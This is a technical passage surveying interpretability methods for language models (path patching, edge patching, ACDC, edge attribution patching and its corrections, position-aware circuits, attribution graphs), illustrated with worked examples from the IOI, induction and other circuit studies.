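Later components cannot offset a patch if the researcher holds them fixed. Path patching does this selectively, changing the signal along chosen paths between components while the other paths keep their original values. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their IOI study to distinguish heads that write to the output directly from heads that act through other heads.

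Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching does not distinguish. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and strengthens (amplification) or weakens (calibration) its signal. The earlier head A is a case of calibration, with a direct effect of 2.0 and an effect of −1.5 through B. Patching A gives a total effect of 0.5, which mediation through B could also produce. Patching only the direct path from A to the output gives 2.0 with calibration and 0 with mediation.

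### The sender-receiver algorithm

The researcher chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to one or more later heads or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean input and on the corrupted input, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the model on the clean input again, and overwrite the sender's output with its corrupted value. Freeze every other head by overwriting its output with its saved clean value. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
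3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the model on the clean input once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched clean run.

Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the run in step 4 is unnecessary because the recorded value already determines the logits.

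Step 2 freezes the other heads because every later component reads the residual stream and would otherwise respond to the change in the sender. Let $h(c)$ and $h(r)$ be the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and let $x(c)$ be the clean stream where the receiver reads it. The receiver then reads

$$\tilde{x} = x(c) + \underbrace{h(r) - h(c)}_{\text{sender}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \Delta\mathrm{MLP}_m}_{\text{MLPs in between}}$$

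where $\Delta\mathrm{MLP}_m$ is the change in the output of MLP $m$. With the other heads frozen, the sender's change stays at its own position. The sender must therefore write to a position that the receiver reads.

Freezing the later heads greatly changes the results for the name movers of GPT-2 small. Ordinary noising makes L9H9 look minor and L9H6 look harmful, partly because later heads change their output in response. When Wang and colleagues patched only the paths to the logits, patching either head caused a large drop, as did patching L10H0, the third name mover. Patching the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, caused large increases.

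Each measurement still covers many paths. The sender's corrupted value combines all the routes from the input to the sender, and the receiver's new value affects the output through everything that comes after it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) likewise describes path patching in general as ablating a set of paths that share certain edges.

### Frozen or recomputed MLPs

Because this algorithm recomputes MLPs, the "direct" effect of one head on another includes routes through the MLPs between them. In a small example, a sender adds 2 to the logit difference in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The next MLP adds half of what the sender wrote, and a later head subtracts half of the total written by the sender and the MLP.

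| Intervention on the sender | Lost from the sender | Lost from the MLP | Lost from the later head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all other components | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Freeze the other heads, recompute the MLP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary noising | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Papers use "direct effect" for both 2 and 3. With the logits as receiver, freezing everything gives the change in the sender's own contribution to the logit difference, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Recomputing the MLPs also includes any self-repair they perform, so a "direct effect" measured this way could be much smaller than the sender's own contribution.

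Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit made of attention heads and left the MLPs for later work, so they reasonably treated the MLPs as part of the connections. But their method cannot distinguish whether a receiver reads the sender's own output or an MLP's transformation of it. Running path patching once with the MLPs recomputed and once with them frozen would distinguish these, since the difference between the results comes from the MLPs in between.

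Researchers have used both versions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, let the MLPs recompute. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes freezing the other heads, while *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes freezing all "non-targeted activations".

In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) froze everything except the receiver. They studied a 12-layer model that scores how well a document matches a search query, and their altered documents contained one extra query word. When they patched the paths to the score, they found four heads in layer 10 that each changed it by more than 30%. Using those heads as receivers, they found two more groups in earlier layers. They could therefore trace a chain of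 heads even with the MLPs frozen.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, also freeze every component off the tested path. Their prompts describe someone turning around in a room and seeing an object after each turn, and the model must name the object in view after the last turn. The corrupted prompt reverses the direction of the last turn. Reversing an earlier turn could contradict later descriptions of objects, and changing the angle could change the number of tokens, so the two runs would no longer line up.

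In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 layers, the heads with large effects on the logits were mainly in layers 21 to 28, and early heads had almost no effect. Knocking out the heads with the largest effects lowered accuracy sharply, while knocking out random heads did not, which is evidence that the late heads matter. The early heads may still matter too, because a head that acts only through later heads must score zero when those heads are frozen. Finding such a head requires moving the receiver back from the logits to the later heads.

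### Queries, keys and values as receivers

An attention head has three inputs that can serve as receivers: the query at the position it writes to, and the keys and values at the positions it reads. Changing a query or key changes the head's attention weights, while changing a value changes the content it copies and leaves the weights alone. An ordinary patch on an earlier head can change all three inputs at once.

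Wang and colleagues found the main parts of the IOI circuit by starting at the logits and using each group of heads they found as the next receiver.

| Receiver | Position of the sender | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Last token | Name movers and negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | Last token | S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | Duplicate token heads L0H1 and L3H0, induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 |
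| Keys of the induction heads | Token after the first "John" | Previous token heads L2H2 and L4H11 |

The second row shows how the choice of receiver separates attending to a token from copying it. The name movers gave the indirect object, "Mary" in the example, an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy the tokens they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the early representation of a name, applied the head's matrix $W_{OV}$, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

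The researchers then patched earlier heads into the name movers' queries to find what directs them to "Mary". Four heads caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so these heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend. The four heads themselves attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

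Wang and colleagues did not test the name movers' keys and values in the same way. They argued that the values mostly copy the input tokens, and that the keys at "Mary" contain little information about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. The experiment establishes a route through the queries but does not rule out routes through the keys or values.

Testing receivers separately can also reveal effects with opposite signs. The duplicate token heads L0H1 and L3H0 help the task through the values of the S-inhibition heads but hurt it through the keys. An ordinary patch on L3H0 would combine these two effects with those along all its other routes.

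Path patching was less suitable for working out what the S-inhibition heads send. Name movers, negative name movers and backup heads in later layers depend on those in earlier layers, and freezing hides these interactions. Wang and colleagues therefore returned to ordinary patching and replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads together. They took the replacements from prompts that changed the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. The results came close to

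$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 when the two names are exchanged. Inverting the position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while exchanging the names alone lowered it only to 1.77. The S-inhibition heads thus mainly send the name movers information about which position to avoid.

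Merullo and colleagues found the same chain of receivers and senders for the IOI task in GPT-2 medium. They then gave the model a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Most of the heads that copied the answer were the same as in IOI, but the heads that affected their queries were different. These heads attended mainly to the object named in the question and to the word "color", so they seemed to direct the copying heads to the right answer.

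A separate experiment supported this interpretation. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

Path patching can also test whether two heads act in series or in parallel, with the later head as the receiver. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied Pythia-1B on prompts whose example labels lead it to the wrong answer. The two heads that most promoted that answer were L10H5 and L11H2, and path patching found only 1.6% mediation between them. Within each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel, so no MLP lies between these two heads, and the result is the same whether MLPs are frozen or recomputed.

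### One copy of the input for every path

The sender-receiver algorithm tests one connection or group of connections at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output. The paper also reversed the test. The researcher states which paths are important, changes all the others, and checks whether the output stays the same.

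Their method uses a reference input $x$ and a counterfactual input $x'$, which play the roles of the clean and corrupted inputs. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each with a skip connection:

$$A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad Y = f_1(A) + A$$

The value $A$ goes both into $f_1$ and around it, so changing $A$ affects both routes. To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network as a tree:

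1. Find a value that more than one later step uses.
2. Copy it, along with everything that computes it, so that each later step has its own copy.
3. Repeat until every value has only one user.

Each path then starts from its own copy of the input:

$$Y(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting all four copies to $x$ gives the original network. To test a claim, the researcher sets the copies on important paths to $x$ and the others to $x'$.

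For example, let $f_0(u) = 2u$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, with $x = 1$ and $x' = 0$. On the reference input, $A = 2 + 1 = 3$ and the output is $9 + 3 = 12$. On the counterfactual input, the output is 0. Changing one path at a time gives the following results.

| Path changed | Input copy | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both layers | $x_0$ | 3² + 2 + 0 = 11 | 1 |
| Through $f_0$, around $f_1$ | $x_1$ | 3² + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |
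| Around $f_0$, through $f_1$ | $x_2$ | (2 + 0)² + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5 |
| Through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | $x_3$ | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |

An ordinary patch on $f_0$ changes $x_1$ and $x_3$ together. The output falls to 1² + 0 + 1 = 2, an effect of 10. This combines an effect of 8 through $f_1$ with an effect of 2 around it. The sender-receiver algorithm also separates the two. With $f_0$ as sender and $f_1$ as receiver, the recorded input to $f_1$ is 1, and inserting it into the reference run gives 1² + 3 = 4, an effect of 8. The four effects in the table add up to 16 rather than 12 because $f_1$ squares the sum of its inputs.

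In this network, $A$ is a recanting witness because changing only the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ requires $A$ to be 1 where it enters $f_1$ and 3 where it bypasses it. The tree holds these two values in separate copies of $A$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

The paths a researcher has to select depend on whether the patch denoises or noises. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising two connections is enough to restore the answer: from "Nobel" to the head that copies it, and from "Peace" to the neuron. The head's output then becomes clean without being patched. A noising test corrupts everything outside the circuit, so it also has to leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

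Nobody could write out the full tree for a language model. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or around them, and then through the MLP or around it. This gives 26 choices per layer and about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths over 12 layers, even before counting the token positions between which the heads move information. But most copies repeat the same calculation. If only the path around $f_0$ into $f_1$ is important, the test computes

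$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x') + x'$$

and the software needs to calculate $f_0(x')$ only once.

This saving depends on giving every unimportant path the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also defend this choice as a way to avoid unrealistic activations. Suppose three components compute the same value and a later component takes their average. If their values on three different counterfactual inputs are 0, 3 and 9, the average is 4, which might never occur in normal operation. A shared input gives all three components the same value, so the average is one the network can produce.

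Sharing the input also means that paths that cancel each other out can count as unimportant together. For example, if $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$, changing either $f_0$ or its skip connection alone alters the output, but changing both does not. This suits a researcher who wants the smallest set of paths that reproduces the output on particular data, but it can leave out a signal that one component writes and another erases, which may be part of how the model computes its output.

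### Scoring a claim about paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a claim $H$ by its average unexplained effect:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(Y(x),\, Y_H(x, x')\big)\big]$$

$Y_H(x, x')$ is the output when the important paths receive $x$ and the others receive $x'$. The function $\delta$ measures how far two outputs differ, and the average runs over pairs of inputs. A perfect claim scores 0. To put the result on a common scale, they divide it by the average total effect, which is the score of the claim that no path is important:

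$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(Y(x), Y(x'))\big]}$$

In the numerical example, if a researcher claims that only the two paths into $f_1$ are important, the output is 3² + 0 + 0 = 9. This leaves 3 of the 12 unexplained, so the claim scores 75%. A claim that all paths are important always scores 100%. The score can fall below 0 if changing some of the paths disturbs the output more than changing the whole input.

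The absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) is taken on each text before averaging, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. If testing a claim raises the loss by 2 on one text and lowers it by 2 on another, the average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 2. An average can still hide rare failures, so when those matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect. The score can also mislead because its denominator is the change in loss from replacing the model's whole input. If the model is usually right and confident, that change is so large that even a poor claim scores close to 100%.

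Claims about paths are stricter than claims about components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside the IOI circuit, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. That test allows any connection among the remaining heads. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, later replaced the activations carried by every path outside the circuit diagram with activations from prompts with randomised names, treating paths for queries, keys, values and positions separately. Paths within the circuit could still pass through any MLP. The average logit difference fell to 1.854, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.127.

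Part of the gap between 87% and 50% may come from connections that the diagram leaves out. But the replacement values also differed, since Wang and colleagues replaced the excluded heads' activations with their averages, while Variengien used activations from other prompts.

### Routes into the induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a standard account of induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence as before. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In general, when token A is followed by token B and A appears again later in the text, the model predicts B.

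They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head L0H0 is a previous token head, and L1H5 and L1H6 are induction heads. The simple account makes one claim about each input to the induction heads:

- **Query:** at the second A, it depends only on that token, which arrives through the skip connection.
- **Key:** at B, it depends only on L0H0, which supplies the information that A came before.
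- **Value:** at B, it depends only on that token, which again arrives through the skip connection.

The reference inputs were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts, and the counterfactual inputs were random texts from the same set. The score was the absolute change in the loss at each token. The 0% mark corresponds to the claim that the two induction heads do not matter at all. Testing this claim changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

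Tested separately, the value claim explained 64.1%, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim about 53%. With all three restrictions applied together, the simple account explained only 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three stages.

| Account | Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 28.2% |
| Same-position attention | From a token through layer 0 heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
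| Longer context | From the tokens shortly before each A | 55.2% |
| Repeated tokens | From B to the key of L1H5, through layer 0 or around it | 73.5% |

**Same-position attention.** Several heads in layer 0 attend partly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the current token back into the stream. The induction heads could learn to read this copy as well as the token itself. To test this, the researchers computed the query from a spliced input, with the current token from the reference text and all earlier tokens from the counterfactual text. Allowing these copies raised the query score from 48.7% to 72.6% and the value score from 64.1% to 86.2%.

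The induction heads therefore receive the current token through at least two kinds of route. Patching the residual stream between the layers would change both together. Patching a layer 0 head would change its copy of the current token along with any information it had moved from earlier tokens.

The key score rose only from 53.5% to 55.8%. In this version, the key could depend only on the token before B, so the result suggested that earlier tokens also mattered. Head L0H6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer sequence before predicting B. Allowing a window of three tokens raised the combined score for queries and keys from 52.5% to 59.5%. An ordinary patch on the key would have included the whole earlier context, so it could not have shown how many tokens the match uses.

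To find what was still missing, the researchers kept one text fixed, averaged over many counterfactual texts, and checked which tokens' loss rose or fell. Loss tended to rise on tokens such as "Newport" when they had already appeared in the text. One passage contained "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". After the second "Newport", the original model expected "Folk" again. The patched model was worse at induction, so it predicted "Jazz" better.

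Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that L1H5 also does what they call parroting, which means it raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them. This requires the head's key to depend on B itself, which the induction account does not allow. Adding the missing routes to the key raised the score by 18.3 percentage points. Patching the head's output would not separate induction from parroting, because the same output vector carries both.

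A higher score alone is weak evidence for a refinement, because including every path would give 100%. Parroting has independent support, since L1H5 attends repeatedly to particular names regardless of context. The researchers also tested the longer-context account on two subsets of tokens before adding the parroting routes. The unexplained effect was 24% of the baseline on tokens where induction helps, a subset taken from *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, and 54% on uncommon tokens that had already appeared in the text.

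The final account leaves 26.5% unexplained, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the heads may have other behaviours. Their score also tests only whether the chosen paths are sufficient to reproduce the model's predictions, not whether they include every path the model uses.

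## Patching and scoring edges at scale

Path patching tests one edge at a time, with several runs for each. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, even before distinguishing token positions.

Testing fewer heads reduces the work. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads with low scores, using one score that favours heads whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of the search space on average and cut the computation needed for path patching by 60–93%. Testing every edge in a model requires a simpler intervention.

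### The edge patch

An edge patch changes what one component contributes to the input of one later component. It works like path patching with the MLPs frozen. With $h$ for the sender's output and $x$ for the receiver's input, as before, the receiver reads

$$\tilde{x} = x(c) - h(c) + h(r)$$

The receiver and everything after it recompute. All other components still read the sender's clean output.

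Patching an edge isolates only the step from sender to receiver. The change in the receiver then spreads along every route to the logits, so the edge's score includes the total effect of that change. In the earlier example, a sender adds 2 to the logit difference, an MLP adds half of that, and a later head subtracts half of what both wrote. Patching the edge from the sender to the MLP removes the MLP's contribution of 1, but the head then subtracts 0.5 less. The edge's effect is 0.5, the sum of 1 along the direct route from the MLP to the logits and −0.5 through the head. An edge can therefore score near zero because the effects of important paths through it cancel.

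### Following one path to the logits

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), separate such paths by passing a change along one path and nowhere else. For a path from $a$ through $b$ and $d$ to the logits, they compute

$$\Delta_a = a(r) - a(c)$$

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

$$\Delta_d = f_d(x_d + \Delta_b) - f_d(x_d)$$

$x_b$ and $x_d$ are the clean inputs of $b$ and $d$, and $f_b$ and $f_d$ are the functions these components compute. Only $\Delta_d$ enters the final residual stream, so every other path keeps its clean value. In the example above, this gives 1 for one path and −0.5 for the other. The result is the same as if the path had its own copy of the input in a rewritten tree, but only the components on the path need to run.

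There are still too many paths to search exhaustively. Brunello and colleagues start at the logits, extend paths backwards one component at a time, and drop any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. They assume that a longer path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when a component receives opposite signals from two senders, because the component's own effect may then be negligible and the search drops it before reaching either sender.

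On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. As the threshold falls, the number of paths grows exponentially, and each additional edge requires evaluating more of them. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

### Pruning backwards with ACDC

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches over edges instead of paths:

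1. Start with the whole network running on the clean input.
2. Visit the components in order from the logits back to the input.
3. At each component, patch one incoming edge with its corrupted value and measure the change in the output.
4. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Return the edges that remain clean as the circuit.

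ACDC leaves rejected edges corrupted, so each rejection changes which routes can bypass the edges tested later. This lets ACDC find one of two redundant edges, whereas testing each edge in an otherwise clean run would miss both. If the output is the maximum of two signals, corrupting the first edge changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The second edge then carries the whole output, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested the edges in the opposite order, it would keep the first edge instead. Both possible circuits reproduce the output without showing that the edges are redundant.

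ACDC also needs about one run per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### Scoring every edge from one gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let $F(x)$ be the score as a function of the receiver's input, with everything after the receiver free to respond. An edge patch shifts this input by $\delta = h(r) - h(c)$. If the shift is small, the score changes by approximately the shift times the slope:

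$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) \approx \big(h(r) - h(c)\big)^\top \nabla F(x)$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges by the absolute value of this estimate. Like attribution patching for components, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, plus a dot product for each edge. The gradient sums effects over all routes after the receiver, so effects of opposite sign can cancel, as they do for whole components. GradDrop addresses this problem.

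The method also needs a suitable metric. Conmy and colleagues had recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. In the unpatched run, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits researchers had found by hand for three tasks. EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of them, but its estimates for individual edges were poor. For a small model completing Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true edge effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

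Syed and colleagues took the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are, but scatter alone would produce a slope of about one half. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation, here $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the true effects must have had nearly the same spread. Better evidence for overestimation comes from the outlying edges, where the score levelled off as Syed and colleagues moved the edge gradually towards its corrupted value.

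### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

A gradient taken at the starting point is misleading when the slope changes between the original and patched inputs. Suppose a component squares its input, and an edge patch lowers that input from 3 to 1. The output falls by 8, from 9 to 1. The slope at 3 is 6, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 6 × 2 = 12.

Integrated gradients replace the initial slope with its average between the two values:

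$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) = \delta^\top \int_0^1 \nabla F(x + t\delta)\, dt$$

In the example, the average slope is 4, which gives the correct fall of 8. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. Doing this separately for every component takes a lot of compute, so the usual edge version, EAP-IG, moves many activations at once, which changes part of the bypass along with the edge.

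Brunello and colleagues report how circuits from several methods performed on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The table shows the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the whole model's, where 0 is best. MCQA is a multiple-choice task.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| True edge patches | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
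| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On Qwen-2.5, both gradient estimates produced better circuits than the patches they approximate. One possible reason is that an edge patch changes one edge while the bypass stays clean, whereas testing a circuit corrupts all the excluded edges together. The benchmark also puts path methods at a disadvantage because it requires a score for each edge. Brunello and colleagues therefore had to sum the scores of all the paths through an edge, and the total no longer shows how much each path contributed.

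Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the gradient estimate with the curvature of the score:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta^\top \nabla F(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian of $F$. In the squaring example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which corrects the estimated change from −12 to the true −8. A second backward pass gives $H\delta$ directly, so the correction does not require the full matrix. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

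The tests covered attention heads and MLP units, not edges. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step correction and the ten-point integrated gradients take about the same amount of compute.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
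| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | Too expensive |

A single step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, because the change was too large for one curvature term to describe. On factual recall, even five steps left most of the error. Both methods should converge to the true effect with enough steps, yet both have an error of about 40% for Gemma-2-2B. Either the score changes too sharply for five or ten steps to capture, or the estimates and the reference patches differ in some other way.

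The curvature comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component's activation function. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of that function, the error exceeded 750%. They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate to flag unreliable scores. In GPT-2 small, this ratio flagged L4H11, a previous token head in the IOI circuit. The head ranked 7th by true effect, 27th by the uncorrected estimate and 12th after the correction.

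### Separating token positions

EAP usually sums an edge's scores over all token positions. If an edge scores +5 at one position and −4.8 at another, its total is only 0.2. An edge with small scores at many positions can also outrank one that matters greatly at a single position.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When they ranked edges with and without cancellation between positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their total size over all positions, rather than by their largest score at any one position, gave a difference of 17.5%.

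Their method scores each edge at each position and adds edges between positions inside every attention head. To score these cross-position edges, it replaces one query, key or value vector with its corrupted value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. As in AtP\*, recomputing the output exactly avoids errors from saturated attention.

When prompts differ in length, the same position number may refer to different parts of each prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and average the scores of corresponding spans across prompts. A language model can create the labels. The spans must occur in the same order in every prompt. The method still adds signed scores within a span and across prompts, so positive and negative scores can partly cancel.

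On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as position-blind circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Part of this difference is automatic, because a position-blind circuit must keep an edge at every position or at none. Position-aware circuits were also smaller for a given accuracy on IOI and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B.

### Attribution graphs and the choice of attention

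Heads and MLPs each do many unrelated things, so an edge between two of them can mix several signals. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use smaller units called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a small number of active features.

With this substitute in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer model kept the same most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that restore the model's exact activations. They also freeze the attention weights and the sizes by which normalisation divides the stream. Every direct effect between features is then linear. If $a_s$ is the activity of source feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight on target feature $t$, the edge between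 them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold is applied. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear routes between the two features, including chains of several attention heads, so one edge in this graph can cover many of the edges that ACDC tests.

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show how the model computed those patterns. For the IOI circuit, the graph would include the name that the name movers copy but omit how the S-inhibition heads direct them to it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

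Anthropic researchers addressed this gap four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score before the softmax, which is a product of the streams at the two positions. If the query position has features $f_i$ with activities $a_i$, and the key position has features $g_j$ with activities $b_j$, then

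$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. To avoid chains of heads, they use features of the residual stream at every layer, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

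In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing these features from the keys of selected heads stopped the model from repeating "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention of the other heads. They suggest that without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop, which is a form of self-repair.

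The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at competing positions. Researchers can inspect those scores, but the method does not automatically identify which of these positions matter.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into sparse units called Lorsa and uses them to trace induction in a two-layer model. The February 2026 notes for OpenMOSS's software library *Llamascopium* introduce Complete Replacement Models, which combine Lorsa units with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides circuit graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that explain which tokens each attention unit attends to. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues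 (2026) instead split the query-key space into a few interpretable parts.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention sparse. Most attention components then have no effect on the computation, which makes the edges of an attribution graph much easier to explain. These explanations apply to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

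Many researchers still freeze attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so and notes that its edges omit effects on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) also treats attention as constant.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Even with exact edge patches, the circuit can depend on the prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the prompts differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data. Rare tokens produced larger circuits, and circuits for different frequency ranges contained different edges.

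ACDC found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but the differences did not correspond to different computations. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and exchanging internal activations between frequency ranges left the behaviour intact. Repeated searches within the same range also returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy: when several edges can do the same job, small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

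To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. For the copying task, however, the tests could miss very small differences, and they did not examine token positions or individual features.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra edges can carry the computation even when the search has missed edges the circuit needs.

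One suggestion is to repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs. But if three edges are interchangeable and each run keeps a different one, none appears in most runs, so this method could discard a redundant mechanism entirely. This seems to have mattered little in the copying task, since the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

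## What path patching leaves uncertain

When edges are redundant, several circuits can fit the same measurements equally well. Even an exact patch on a single path leaves some uncertainty, because the path's contribution depends on the state of the other paths.

### Path effects do not add up

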